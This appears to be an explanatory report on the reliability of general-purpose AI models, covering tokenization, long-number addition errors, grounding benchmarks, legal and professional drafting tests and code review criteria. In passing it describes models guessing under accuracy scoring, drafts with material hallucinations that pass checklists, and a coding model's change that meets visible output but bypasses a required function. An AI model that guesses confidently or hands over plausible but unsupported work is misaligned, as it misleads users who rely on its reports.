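# Where general-purpose AI is reliable and where it fails: numbers, drafting, obscure facts and conflicting evidence

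## How a general-purpose model produces an answer, and what counts as reliable

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large and varied body of data and can then do many tasks, such as answering questions, drafting letters, writing code, reading charts or making pictures. The best-known kind is the language model, which produces text and powers chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

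The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the capabilities of general-purpose models as "jagged" because the same system can excel at difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the results that mathematicians have reached with language models, but this does not imply that a model will add two long numbers correctly. Explaining this unevenness requires a rough picture of how a model produces an answer, and a stricter idea of "reliable" than a single score can give.

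### Learning to predict the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are units such as a word, part of a word or a group of digits. In Liu's example, "apple" is a single token, while "unbelievable" splits into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers derive the list of tokens from a body of text before training, and the list then stays fixed. A sum such as 48,213 + 7,905 may therefore reach the model as a few chunks of digits, whose boundaries need not match the place-value columns used in written addition.

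The model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Given "The capital of France is", it might put a probability of 0.95 on "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again. A page of text takes several hundred rounds. Because the choice of token usually involves chance, the same request can produce different answers.

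The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numerical weights, often many billions of them. Developers set these weights in stages, starting with pretraining. The model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model picks up spelling, grammar, the capital of France and the plot of *Hamlet* all as by-products of prediction, without anyone entering facts one by one.

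Post-training then adjusts the parameters further so that the model responds to requests instead of continuing text. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the use of example answers and human rankings of competing answers at this stage. Developers also reward answers that a program can check, which works well for mathematics and code but less obviously for history or medicine.

An image generator learns from pictures with captions. In one widespread method, training adds random noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove the noise, guided by the caption. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description.

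### Where the content of an answer comes from

Suppose a user asks what year a small local museum opened. If the request contains only the question, the model has to answer from stored knowledge, meaning whatever it can produce from its parameters. The parameters make some continuations more probable than others, and a year is always a probable continuation of "the museum opened in". They contain no table of museums where an empty row would show that the date is missing. The model can therefore produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no support in any source.

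Now suppose the user pastes the museum's brochure above the question. The brochure becomes part of the context, which is everything the model receives with the request. A mechanism called attention lets each token draw on the other tokens in the context and gives more weight to the relevant ones, so the model can carry the year from the brochure into its answer. Reading from context and recalling from parameters are different abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual tests from Google, scores them separately because a model that summarises a supplied document well may still be poor at recalling facts, and the other way round.

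Three additions change what happens between question and answer.

Thinking is intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. Each step joins the context, so later tokens can depend on it, and the model can work through a long calculation or argument in short pieces. Thinking brings in no outside facts, however. If the museum's opening year left no usable trace in the parameters, thinking longer will only produce a better-argued guess. Türkoğlu also warns that a readable chain of steps does not prove that the final answer is correct.

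Retrieval brings in outside facts. Software fetches documents, for example by web search, and places them in the model's context. The model then doesn't have to recall the fact, but the search may return the wrong document or one that contains an error, and the model may fail to use the right passage even when it is there.

With a code tool, the model can use an ordinary program to do a calculation. Liu describes how the model writes a request in an agreed format, the software around the model executes it and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The program adds a long sum exactly, but the model still has to make the request, state the problem correctly and copy the result. A score for "the model" can therefore mean quite different things depending on whether thinking, search and code were switched on, and comparisons that don't report these settings are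 hard to interpret.

### Four measures of reliability

Average accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is the usual headline figure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not distinguish a system that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

In an invented example, two models each answer the same ten questions ten times. Model A is right every time on eight questions and wrong every time on the other two, both of which concern events before 1800. Model B is right on eight of the ten runs for each question.

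| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Questions answered correctly on all ten runs | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Outcome consistency (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The accuracy is identical. The middle row follows *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which separates average success from the share of tasks that succeed on every repeated run. The last row uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues that averages (2*p* − 1)² over the questions, where *p* is the share of runs that were right on a question. The value is 1 when the model is always right or always wrong on each question, and 0 when its runs on every question split evenly between right and wrong.

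A user of Model A can learn to check anything before 1800 and rely on the rest, while a user of Model B has to check everything. But B's errors, unlike A's, can easily be reduced by repeating the question. If the runs are independent, the majority answer of five runs from B is right about 94% of the time, whereas A gives the same answer each time. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence of reliability, since Model A is perfectly consistent even when it gives the same wrong answer ten times.

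Consistency also covers rewording. A reliable system should treat "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by dividing accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, treat unstable success as a distinct kind of failure, harder to detect than inability because a single test run will not reveal it.

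Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. The test *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty and objections to a faulty question as abstention, but not a direct answer without caveats. A model may have reason to abstain because of the limits of its stored knowledge or, as *Twin Worlds* (2026) adds, the limits of the available evidence.

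Accuracy gives a model no credit for abstaining when it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, consider a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Accuracy sets the penalty at zero, so even a wild guess scores at least as well as abstaining. A hallucination rate makes this guessing visible by measuring wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct.

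Faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied documents support the claims in an answer, and a faithful answer can still be false. If the museum opened in 1913 but the brochure misprints the year as 1931, a model that answers 1931 is faithful but wrong. Giving the correct year from stored knowledge would be unfaithful, which may please the visitor, but the same behavior would worry a lawyer who had asked for a summary of a particular contract. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering inside companies, adds a mixed case, in which a response contains the expected answer along with claims the evidence doesn't support.

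Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, propose a way to measure whether a model relies on the text it is given. They ask the model the same question twice, once with a text that contains the key information and once with a minimally altered text that lacks it. A faithful model answers the first time and abstains the second. If it answers correctly without the key information, it has probably used stored knowledge. Many other tests measure what share of an answer's claims the documents support, but *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) objects that this rewards saying very little. For example, a one-line summary of a forty-page report can be fully supported but nearly useless.

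### Three explanations and how to test them

There are three common explanations for why a model might do well on one task and badly on a similar one. Each is useful only if some observation could count against it.

According to the data-frequency explanation, a model is more accurate on facts and patterns that appear more often in its pretraining data, other things being equal. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that the expected effect of a fact on the model's parameters is proportional to how often the fact occurs. Training reinforces common facts many times but rare facts only a few, and later training on other material can overwrite the effect of the rare ones. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly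 once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. This lower bound applies before post-training and without retrieval, either of which can reduce the rate.

This explanation would be weaker if accuracy stayed flat as frequency in the training data rose among questions of similar difficulty, or if models failed on material that is plainly common. If models succeeded on items that almost certainly never appeared in the data, such as the sum of two random thirty-digit numbers, that would show that the item itself need not be frequent, although the general pattern of addition might still be. Frequency is hard to measure because many developers disclose little about their training data. Researchers often have to estimate it from a substitute, such as the number of web pages that mention a person.

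According to the evidence-conflict explanation, errors concentrate where sources disagree with one another or with the model's stored knowledge. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) describes how a model may keep a wrong answer from stored knowledge despite correct evidence in the context, or accept fluent evidence that is false. The natural test is to keep the question fixed and change only whether the sources agree. If the model makes as many errors with agreeing sources as with conflicting ones, conflict is not the cause.

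The correlated-categories explanation is that when features usually occur together, a model learns to infer one from the other. Nearly every dog in the data has four legs, so "dog" may be enough to produce "four" whatever the picture shows. Badhe and colleagues give an example from text, in which a model asked about a particular person born in 18th-century France may predict a peasant because that is the statistically likely description. This explanation is more specific than the other two because it predicts which wrong answer to expect. With a picture of a five-legged dog, most wrong answers should be four. It would count against the explanation if the errors were spread evenly over three, four and six, or if the model miscounted the limbs of an unfamiliar invented creature just as often.

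One case can fit all three descriptions. A picture of a five-legged dog is rare in the data, contradicts the model's stored knowledge, and separates two features that normally go together. Failure on such a picture therefore doesn't favor any of the three, and only tests that vary one factor at a time can distinguish them.

Some failures may come from the procedure a task requires and have little to do with data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model has to count letters, but it receives tokens. The question involves no rare fact or disputed source. In their later paper, Kalai and colleagues likewise attribute counting errors to a poor representation inside the model, and distinguish them from errors about arbitrary facts, where the data contain no pattern to learn. Song and colleagues point to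 another procedural limit, a restricted working memory that fails when a task requires the model to keep track of too much at once. If procedure is the cause, errors should increase with the number of steps even when each step is familiar, and a code tool should remove most of them, while a web search should make little difference.

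## Adding long numbers

Addition is a clean test of the procedural explanation because the answers are indisputable and a tester can make the task longer without making any step harder. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes a hundred small sums, each of two digits and sometimes a carried 1. A few lines of ordinary code can correctly add numbers of any length.

### Accuracy from 1 to 100 digits

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, drew 100 pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. They sent each pair to six models with the request "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. They graded generously, ignoring commas and accepting any response that contained the correct number, even if it went on to give a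 different one.

The accuracy of every model that worked without a code tool fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Bigger models generally did better. Some models were more accurate at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones, so the decline was not smooth. The researchers tried several other wordings of the prompt and found none that helped significantly.

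Several of these models can think before answering, but Bie and colleagues do not report how much thinking they allowed. The prompt also asked for the answer alone, so the results apply mainly to sums done without visible working.

### Misaligned numbers and close carries

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. The first is misalignment, in which the digits of one number slip sideways relative to the other. Take 482,915 + 370,264, with the correct sum on the left and a slip of one place on the right:

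```
  482915         482915
+ 370264       +  370264
--------       ---------
  853179         5199414
```

When a model misaligns the numbers it is adding, nearly the whole answer is wrong. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. The Gemini and Gemma models were typically off by one place, while Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o tended to be off by three.

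The other pattern is a wrong carry in a column that totals 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues call these columns "close carries". In 34 + 25 the units add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 59, but a model that carries a 1 anyway gives 69. In 35 + 25 the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry gives 50 instead of 60. The error usually changes few digits, so the answer still looks plausible.

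Sums in which a column only just carries, or only just fails to, are awkward for a language model because it writes from left to right, while carries travel from right to left. In 2,746 + 3,253, the last three columns each add up to 9, and the answer is 5,999. If the first number is 2,747, the answer is 6,000. The first digit of the answer here depends on the last column, and a model that writes only the answer has to work out that digit before writing anything else.

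Together, the two patterns cover 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest share was 55.6%, for Gemma 3 27B. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct one and occasionally thousands of digits long. These patterns describe only the output, so an answer that looks misaligned doesn't prove that the model internally lined up two rows of digits and made a mistake.

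### Digits in groups of three

GPT-5 is significantly more accurate at adding numbers when their length is a multiple of three digits. This is likely because its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remainder in a shorter token at the end.

| Number | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 482,915,376 (nine digits) | 482 · 915 · 376 |
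| 48,291,537 (eight digits) | 482 · 915 · 37 |

In a nine-digit number, the tokens match the groups between the commas, but in an eight-digit number, the token "915" straddles a comma and the last token covers only the tens and units. The place value of the same three digits therefore depends on the number's length.

The other models' results fit this account. Misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to use three-digit tokens, rise and fall with the same period of three. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to give each digit its own token, don't show this pattern. But they made more misalignment errors overall, so long tokens may help, and the errors may come from the occasional short token at the end. Bie and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Singh and Strouse, who made GPT-4 more accurate by inserting separators that forced the digits to be grouped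 from the right.

### How small error rates add up

Close carries also suggest a simple formula for how accuracy falls with length. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and makes no other errors. Its probability of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Counting pairs of digits gives the expected number of close carries in a random sum. A column's two digits can form 100 equally likely pairs. If no carry comes in from the right, the column totals 9 or 10 when the digits add up to 9 (10 pairs) or 10 (9 pairs). If a carry does come in, the digits must add up to 8 (9 pairs) or 9 (10 pairs). The chance of a close carry is 19% in both cases, so a 100-digit sum should contain about 19. With *p* at 1%, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%.

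| Error rate per close carry | 20 digits | 100 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98% | 83% |
| 1% | 96% | 83% | 15% |
| 5% | 82% | 38% | under 0.1% |

A model that handles 99 out of 100 close carries correctly would get nearly all everyday sums right but fail most thousand-digit ones, because longer sums have more steps, even though each step is no harder.

To test the independence assumption, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They set *p* to match each model's overall error rate, then checked where the first carry error occurred. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly *i* correct carries before the first error is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. The results were often close to this, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted at the final close carry, which is consistent with their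 higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

Even if errors in different columns are independent, errors in repeated attempts may not be. This test did not examine whether the same column would fail again if a user repeated the question. Asking several times and taking the majority answer may therefore help less than one would expect from the formula.

### What happens inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal numerical states, suggests why totals of 9 and 10 are error-prone. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They recorded its internal state as it wrote the digits and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify quantities such as the incoming carry from that state.

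The carry behaved like a quantity on a continuous scale, which Wen and colleagues call the carry potential, rather than like a 0, 1 or 2. In their example, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the true carry is the whole-number part, 1. They propose that the model forms a noisy estimate of the potential and in effect rounds it down. At 1.51 a little noise doesn't change the result, but at 0.99 or 1.01 it can push the estimate across 1 and make the digit wrong by one. As this predicts, errors clustered where the potential was near a whole number and were rare in between.

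This fits the results for the larger models. When two numbers are added, a column total of 9 gives the next column a carry potential of at least 0.9 but less than 1, and a total of 10 gives it at least 1 but less than 1.1. So close carries are exactly the columns within a tenth of the boundary. The match makes the mechanism plausible for GPT-5 or Claude, but Wen and colleagues looked inside a much smaller model doing a somewhat different task.

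Probes could also recover the correct digit from the model's internal state when the model wrote a wrong one. Wen and colleagues used this to build a check that compares two of the internal signals and corrects the digit when they disagree. The check significantly improved accuracy. So at least some errors arise late, when the model turns usable internal information into a single token.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarizes other studies, which describe models as representing numbers with combinations of waves. Slow waves encode a number's approximate size, and fast ones encode remainders, such as whether it is odd or even. Separate circuits seem to handle units, tens and hundreds, even in models that store three digits in one token.

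Bolton and colleagues tested small models on 16,991 multiplications and found that the noisy-carry pattern did not fit, so the carry account may not apply even to closely related operations. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this effect, so similar models can fail in different ways on the same operation.

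### Newer models with room to think

By late 2026, the leading models could reliably do 100-digit sums when allowed to think first. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 31 October 2026, giving each one 20 random sums at each of five lengths. The stronger models ran with thinking at a high setting and a budget of 32,768 tokens per problem, and the description of the runs mentions no code tool. The table gives the number of exact answers out of 20 for six of the models.

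| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models got all 60 of their sums of up to 100 digits right. This is strong evidence of improvement, but their true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 out of 20 sums right at 1,000 digits, which would mean roughly one failure in 3,700 close carries if all its errors were carry errors. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it rests on a single wrong answer and the model did slightly worse at 300 digits.

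Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens in eight of its eleven failures at 1,000 digits, which a user would notice. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete, well within the token budget and in the same form as the correct ones, so a user would have no reason to suspect them without checking. They differed from the true sum in anywhere from 1 to 637 digits.

This test used newer models than the Google test, and its prompt left room for working. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives some idea of what thinking contributes. It compares Gemini 3 at minimal and high thinking settings on a broad set of numerical tasks, of which addition is only one. On numbers longer than the benchmark's normal range, accuracy rose from 63.4% with minimal thinking to 85.0% with high thinking. Within the normal range, it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%. The high setting used about 21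 times as many tokens per request.

Evidence of progress on multiplication is more informal. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) found no model that could multiply two nine-digit numbers in May 2025, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 did so in all five attempts in June 2026. JavaScript had rounded the expected answer in the earlier run, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### Handing the sum to a program

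Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution switched on. It usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum, and accuracy no longer fell steeply with length. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use the tool or miscopied the program's result. A user can check for both problems by confirming that a program ran and that its output matches the answer.

Mohsenvand instead kept the arithmetic inside the model. Software shows a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, one column at a time, with a top digit, a bottom digit and a possible carry. The model gives the total, and the software records it and moves one column to the left. The carry cell has two possible states and each digit cell has eleven, including blank, so the model can meet only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 different addition problems. After training the model on these, Mohsenvand checked every one and proved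 that getting them all right guarantees correct sums for numbers of any length, provided the software works correctly.

On its own, the same model had got none of the 20 ten-digit sums right. The extra training mattered, because without it the model also failed on nearly all the single columns. Once the model could add one column reliably, length was no longer a problem, because the software lined up the digits and kept track of the place. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give the same guarantee when each step can use the earlier steps, as happens in ordinary thinking, so getting many long sums right doesn't guarantee that a chat model will get others right.

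### How far data frequency explains the errors

According to Ni's survey, earlier work on arithmetic supports the data-frequency explanation. It found that accuracy correlated much more closely with how often the numbers appeared in the pretraining data than with the size of the model. The survey gives no figures, but the idea is reasonable because round numbers, dates and small integers are common in ordinary text, while long numbers and worked sums are scarce.

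A model doesn't need to have seen a particular sum in its training data to get it right, since the leading models correctly answered all of Mohsenvand's random thirty-digit sums. Frequency in the data also explains little about which long sums fail. Random sixty-digit numbers are all equally absent from the data, but errors are concentrated where columns total 9 or 10. Rarity alone doesn't explain why GPT-5 adds 99-digit numbers more accurately than 98-digit ones.

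A weaker version of the claim, that the model needs enough examples of the general pattern at a given length, fits the evidence better. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) used LoRA, a light form of additional training, to train the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits. The model scored 91.5% on sums of up to 12 digits, but only 13.0% on those of 13 to 20 digits and zero on longer ones.

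The same study shows that the architecture does not impose this limit, and that a small language model can hold a far better procedure for addition than its ordinary training gave it. An AI agent designed extra components for the model and wrote their weights directly, without training on sums. The agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but in all ten official sessions, across two model sizes, the modified model got every test sum of up to 30 digits exactly right.

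Even these written-in procedures are known to sometimes fail when five to eight neighboring columns each add up to 9, depending on the session. The chance of five such columns in a row at any given place is only 1 in 100,000, so a test on random numbers will almost never catch the fault. An accountant whose totals often come close to round figures might encounter it sooner.

The question contains everything needed for the answer, so conflicting evidence plays no part here. The results best fit the procedural explanation, because errors accumulate with the number of steps that are easy to get wrong, and having a program do those steps removes most of the errors. Training data still affects how good a procedure the model learns.

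### Research mathematics in the same year

Twenty days after Mohsenvand's test, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Bolton and colleagues also count several conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős among AI's results in mathematics.

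The conditions for producing such a proof are very different from those for a sum. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards the final one and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Lean rejects invalid steps, so an error wastes time but does not end up in the finished proof. A model that has to write only the answer to a hundred-digit sum gets one attempt, starts with the digit that depends on all the others, and has no check that would catch a missed carry.

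## Writing documents and code to a brief

A writing task has far more acceptable answers than a long sum, which has one correct total and is wrong if a single digit is off. If a manager pastes a forty-page annual report into a chat and asks for a one-page summary, thousands of different pages would serve the purpose, and the model only has to produce one of them.

Other features of the request help too. The report contains everything the summary needs, so the model can read the revenue figure from its context instead of recalling it. The form is familiar because pretraining data include many summaries, memos and business reports, even if none concerns this company. The manager can also check the result against the report, much as a programmer can test code.

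Suppose the manager also asks how the company's revenue compares with that of its main competitor, which the report never mentions. Most of the page is still easy to write, but one sentence needs a number that is not in the context. The model has to recall it, search for it or point out that it is missing. A figure that the model recalls unreliably looks just like one it copied, and the manager can't check it against the report. References pose the same problem, because a model can invent those too.

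### Staying within a supplied document

The grounding part of the FACTS Leaderboard tests something close to the manager's first request. Cheng and colleagues used documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine and law. Human raters wrote requests for long answers, each with an instruction to use only the document. One request is for a summary of the complications examined in a study of pregnancy after age 40. The raters avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing.

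Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then check the answer. It counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The judges also reject answers that avoid errors by being too vague to help. For example, if a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, they reject "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

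The table shows scores from December 2025 for five models, alongside their scores on two other parts of the leaderboard, where models answer short factual questions without a document.

| Model | Supplied document | Stored knowledge only | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
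| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% |

The top score on this easy kind of task is only 74%, partly because the judges reject some grounded responses. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human raters on 320 responses. Of the responses that the humans considered grounded, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% and GPT-5 accepted 73%. If those rates held on the leaderboard, a model whose every answer satisfied human raters would score only about 78%. Of the responses that the humans rejected, Gemini accepted about half and GPT-5 about a third. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a summary contains an unsupported claim.

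The three columns use different questions, and Cheng and colleagues made the stored-knowledge questions hard by keeping only those that five other models had all failed. The drop from the first column to the second therefore overstates how much accuracy a model loses without the document. Comparing models is more informative. GPT-5 mini comes within four points of Claude 4.5 Opus when it has the document, but gets only about half as many questions right from stored knowledge, partly because it declined to answer two-thirds of them. Gemini 3 Pro recalls far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but stays within the document less often. Writing from supplied material evidently depends little on how much a model knows, so a small, cheap model can be adequate for the manager's summary but a bad choice for the sentence about the competitor.

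### Legal work without partial credit

Professional briefs are longer and stricter. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, built a test in which an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) receives a closed set of documents from a client's case and has to produce work that a partner could review. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source, Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) describes a sample task about a fictional $458 million acquisition. The agent has to read eight important contracts and several other documents, find the clauses that take effect when a company changes owner, assess the risk to the deal and draft a memorandum. The memorandum passes only if it meets all 57 grading criteria, which cover nine legal issues that the test's designers planted in the documents.

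Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* applies this rule to 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. It also gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, even if the work meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis added this check because Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations were a main factor in which drafts lawyers preferred. Three judge models grade each piece of work, and the score is the average share of judges that find it meets every criterion.

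The leaderboard includes models released up to November 2026. These five ran at their maximum thinking setting:

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
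| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

The best model meets 94.4% of the criteria but earns full credit only about a fifth of the time. Small chances of error add up over a long list of criteria, as they do over the carries in a long sum. If a task had 57 criteria and the model had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them less than 4% of the time. The actual rate of full credit is higher, so either the model's misses cluster in certain tasks or many tasks have fewer criteria.

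Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, yet it ranks tenth. Its drafts average more than one material hallucination per task. A lawyer who checked such a memorandum against a list of expected points would be pleased with it, and would find the false statements only by going back to the contracts. The OpenAI models fail differently. Astra for Law averages 0.03 hallucinations per task, so hallucinations can have lost it credit in at most about 3% of tasks, and nearly all of its failures are omissions or mistakes on the listed points.

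More thinking seems to help with completeness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1% at the medium setting and 15.0% at the maximum, while the cost per task rose from $2.49 to $6.35. It rarely hallucinated at either setting.

Drafts with scores this low can still be useful. A lawyer who intends to review everything anyway may save hours with a memorandum that covers 54 of 57 points. But the scores are a strong reason not to send a draft to a client unread.

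### Comparison with professionals

A checklist measures how far a draft falls short of perfection, which human professionals rarely reach either. In OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts instead compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The tasks come from the actual work of people with an average of 14 years' experience and cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output.

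In October 2025 the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality and had been improving at a roughly steady rate. The same models did better with more reasoning, better supporting software and more context. The effect of context is consistent with the idea that writing is easy for models in large part because the material is supplied.

The result is much more favorable than the legal scores, probably in part because the methods differ. A memorandum that misses two of 57 points can still be better than a rushed colleague's. A comparison also depends on what the expert notices, and an expert will see polished formatting at once but may need an hour to find a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

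Later results on the same tasks do not settle how today's models compare with professionals. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2.1, in which models can browse the web and run commands on a computer. It turns blind comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. These ratings put the models in order, but a higher rating does not by itself mean the work is good enough to use.

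For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its general index of capabilities. Epoch is a single organization doing specialized research, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of work, such as routine office correspondence.

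The choice of occupations in a test also matters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy, because the effects of AI are so uneven. Its test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the researchers rate it as bad at software engineering. Anyone choosing a model for one kind of work should therefore use its results for that work rather than its overall average.

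### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programming shares most of the features that make the summary easy. The model can see the existing code, many different programs can do the same job, and public code is plentiful. Tests also check the work faster and more strictly than a human reader. However, a test covers only the cases its author thought of, and code that passes can still be hard to change later.

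Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, therefore asked whether the people in charge of a project would merge a model's change (accept it into the shared code). They work at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They marked some criteria as blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

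Some criteria concern how the code behaves, and ordinary tests can check them. Others restrict which files the model may change or set requirements for the tests it writes. A test for a bug should fail on code that still has the bug, so the graders run the model's tests on the original code and expect them to fail.

Code can produce the right output and still fail its brief. In one task, the model had to create a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text as with the approved solution. But if a developer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of a multi-line warning would go to the file. Bypassing the function violated a blocking criterion, so the whole solution failed.

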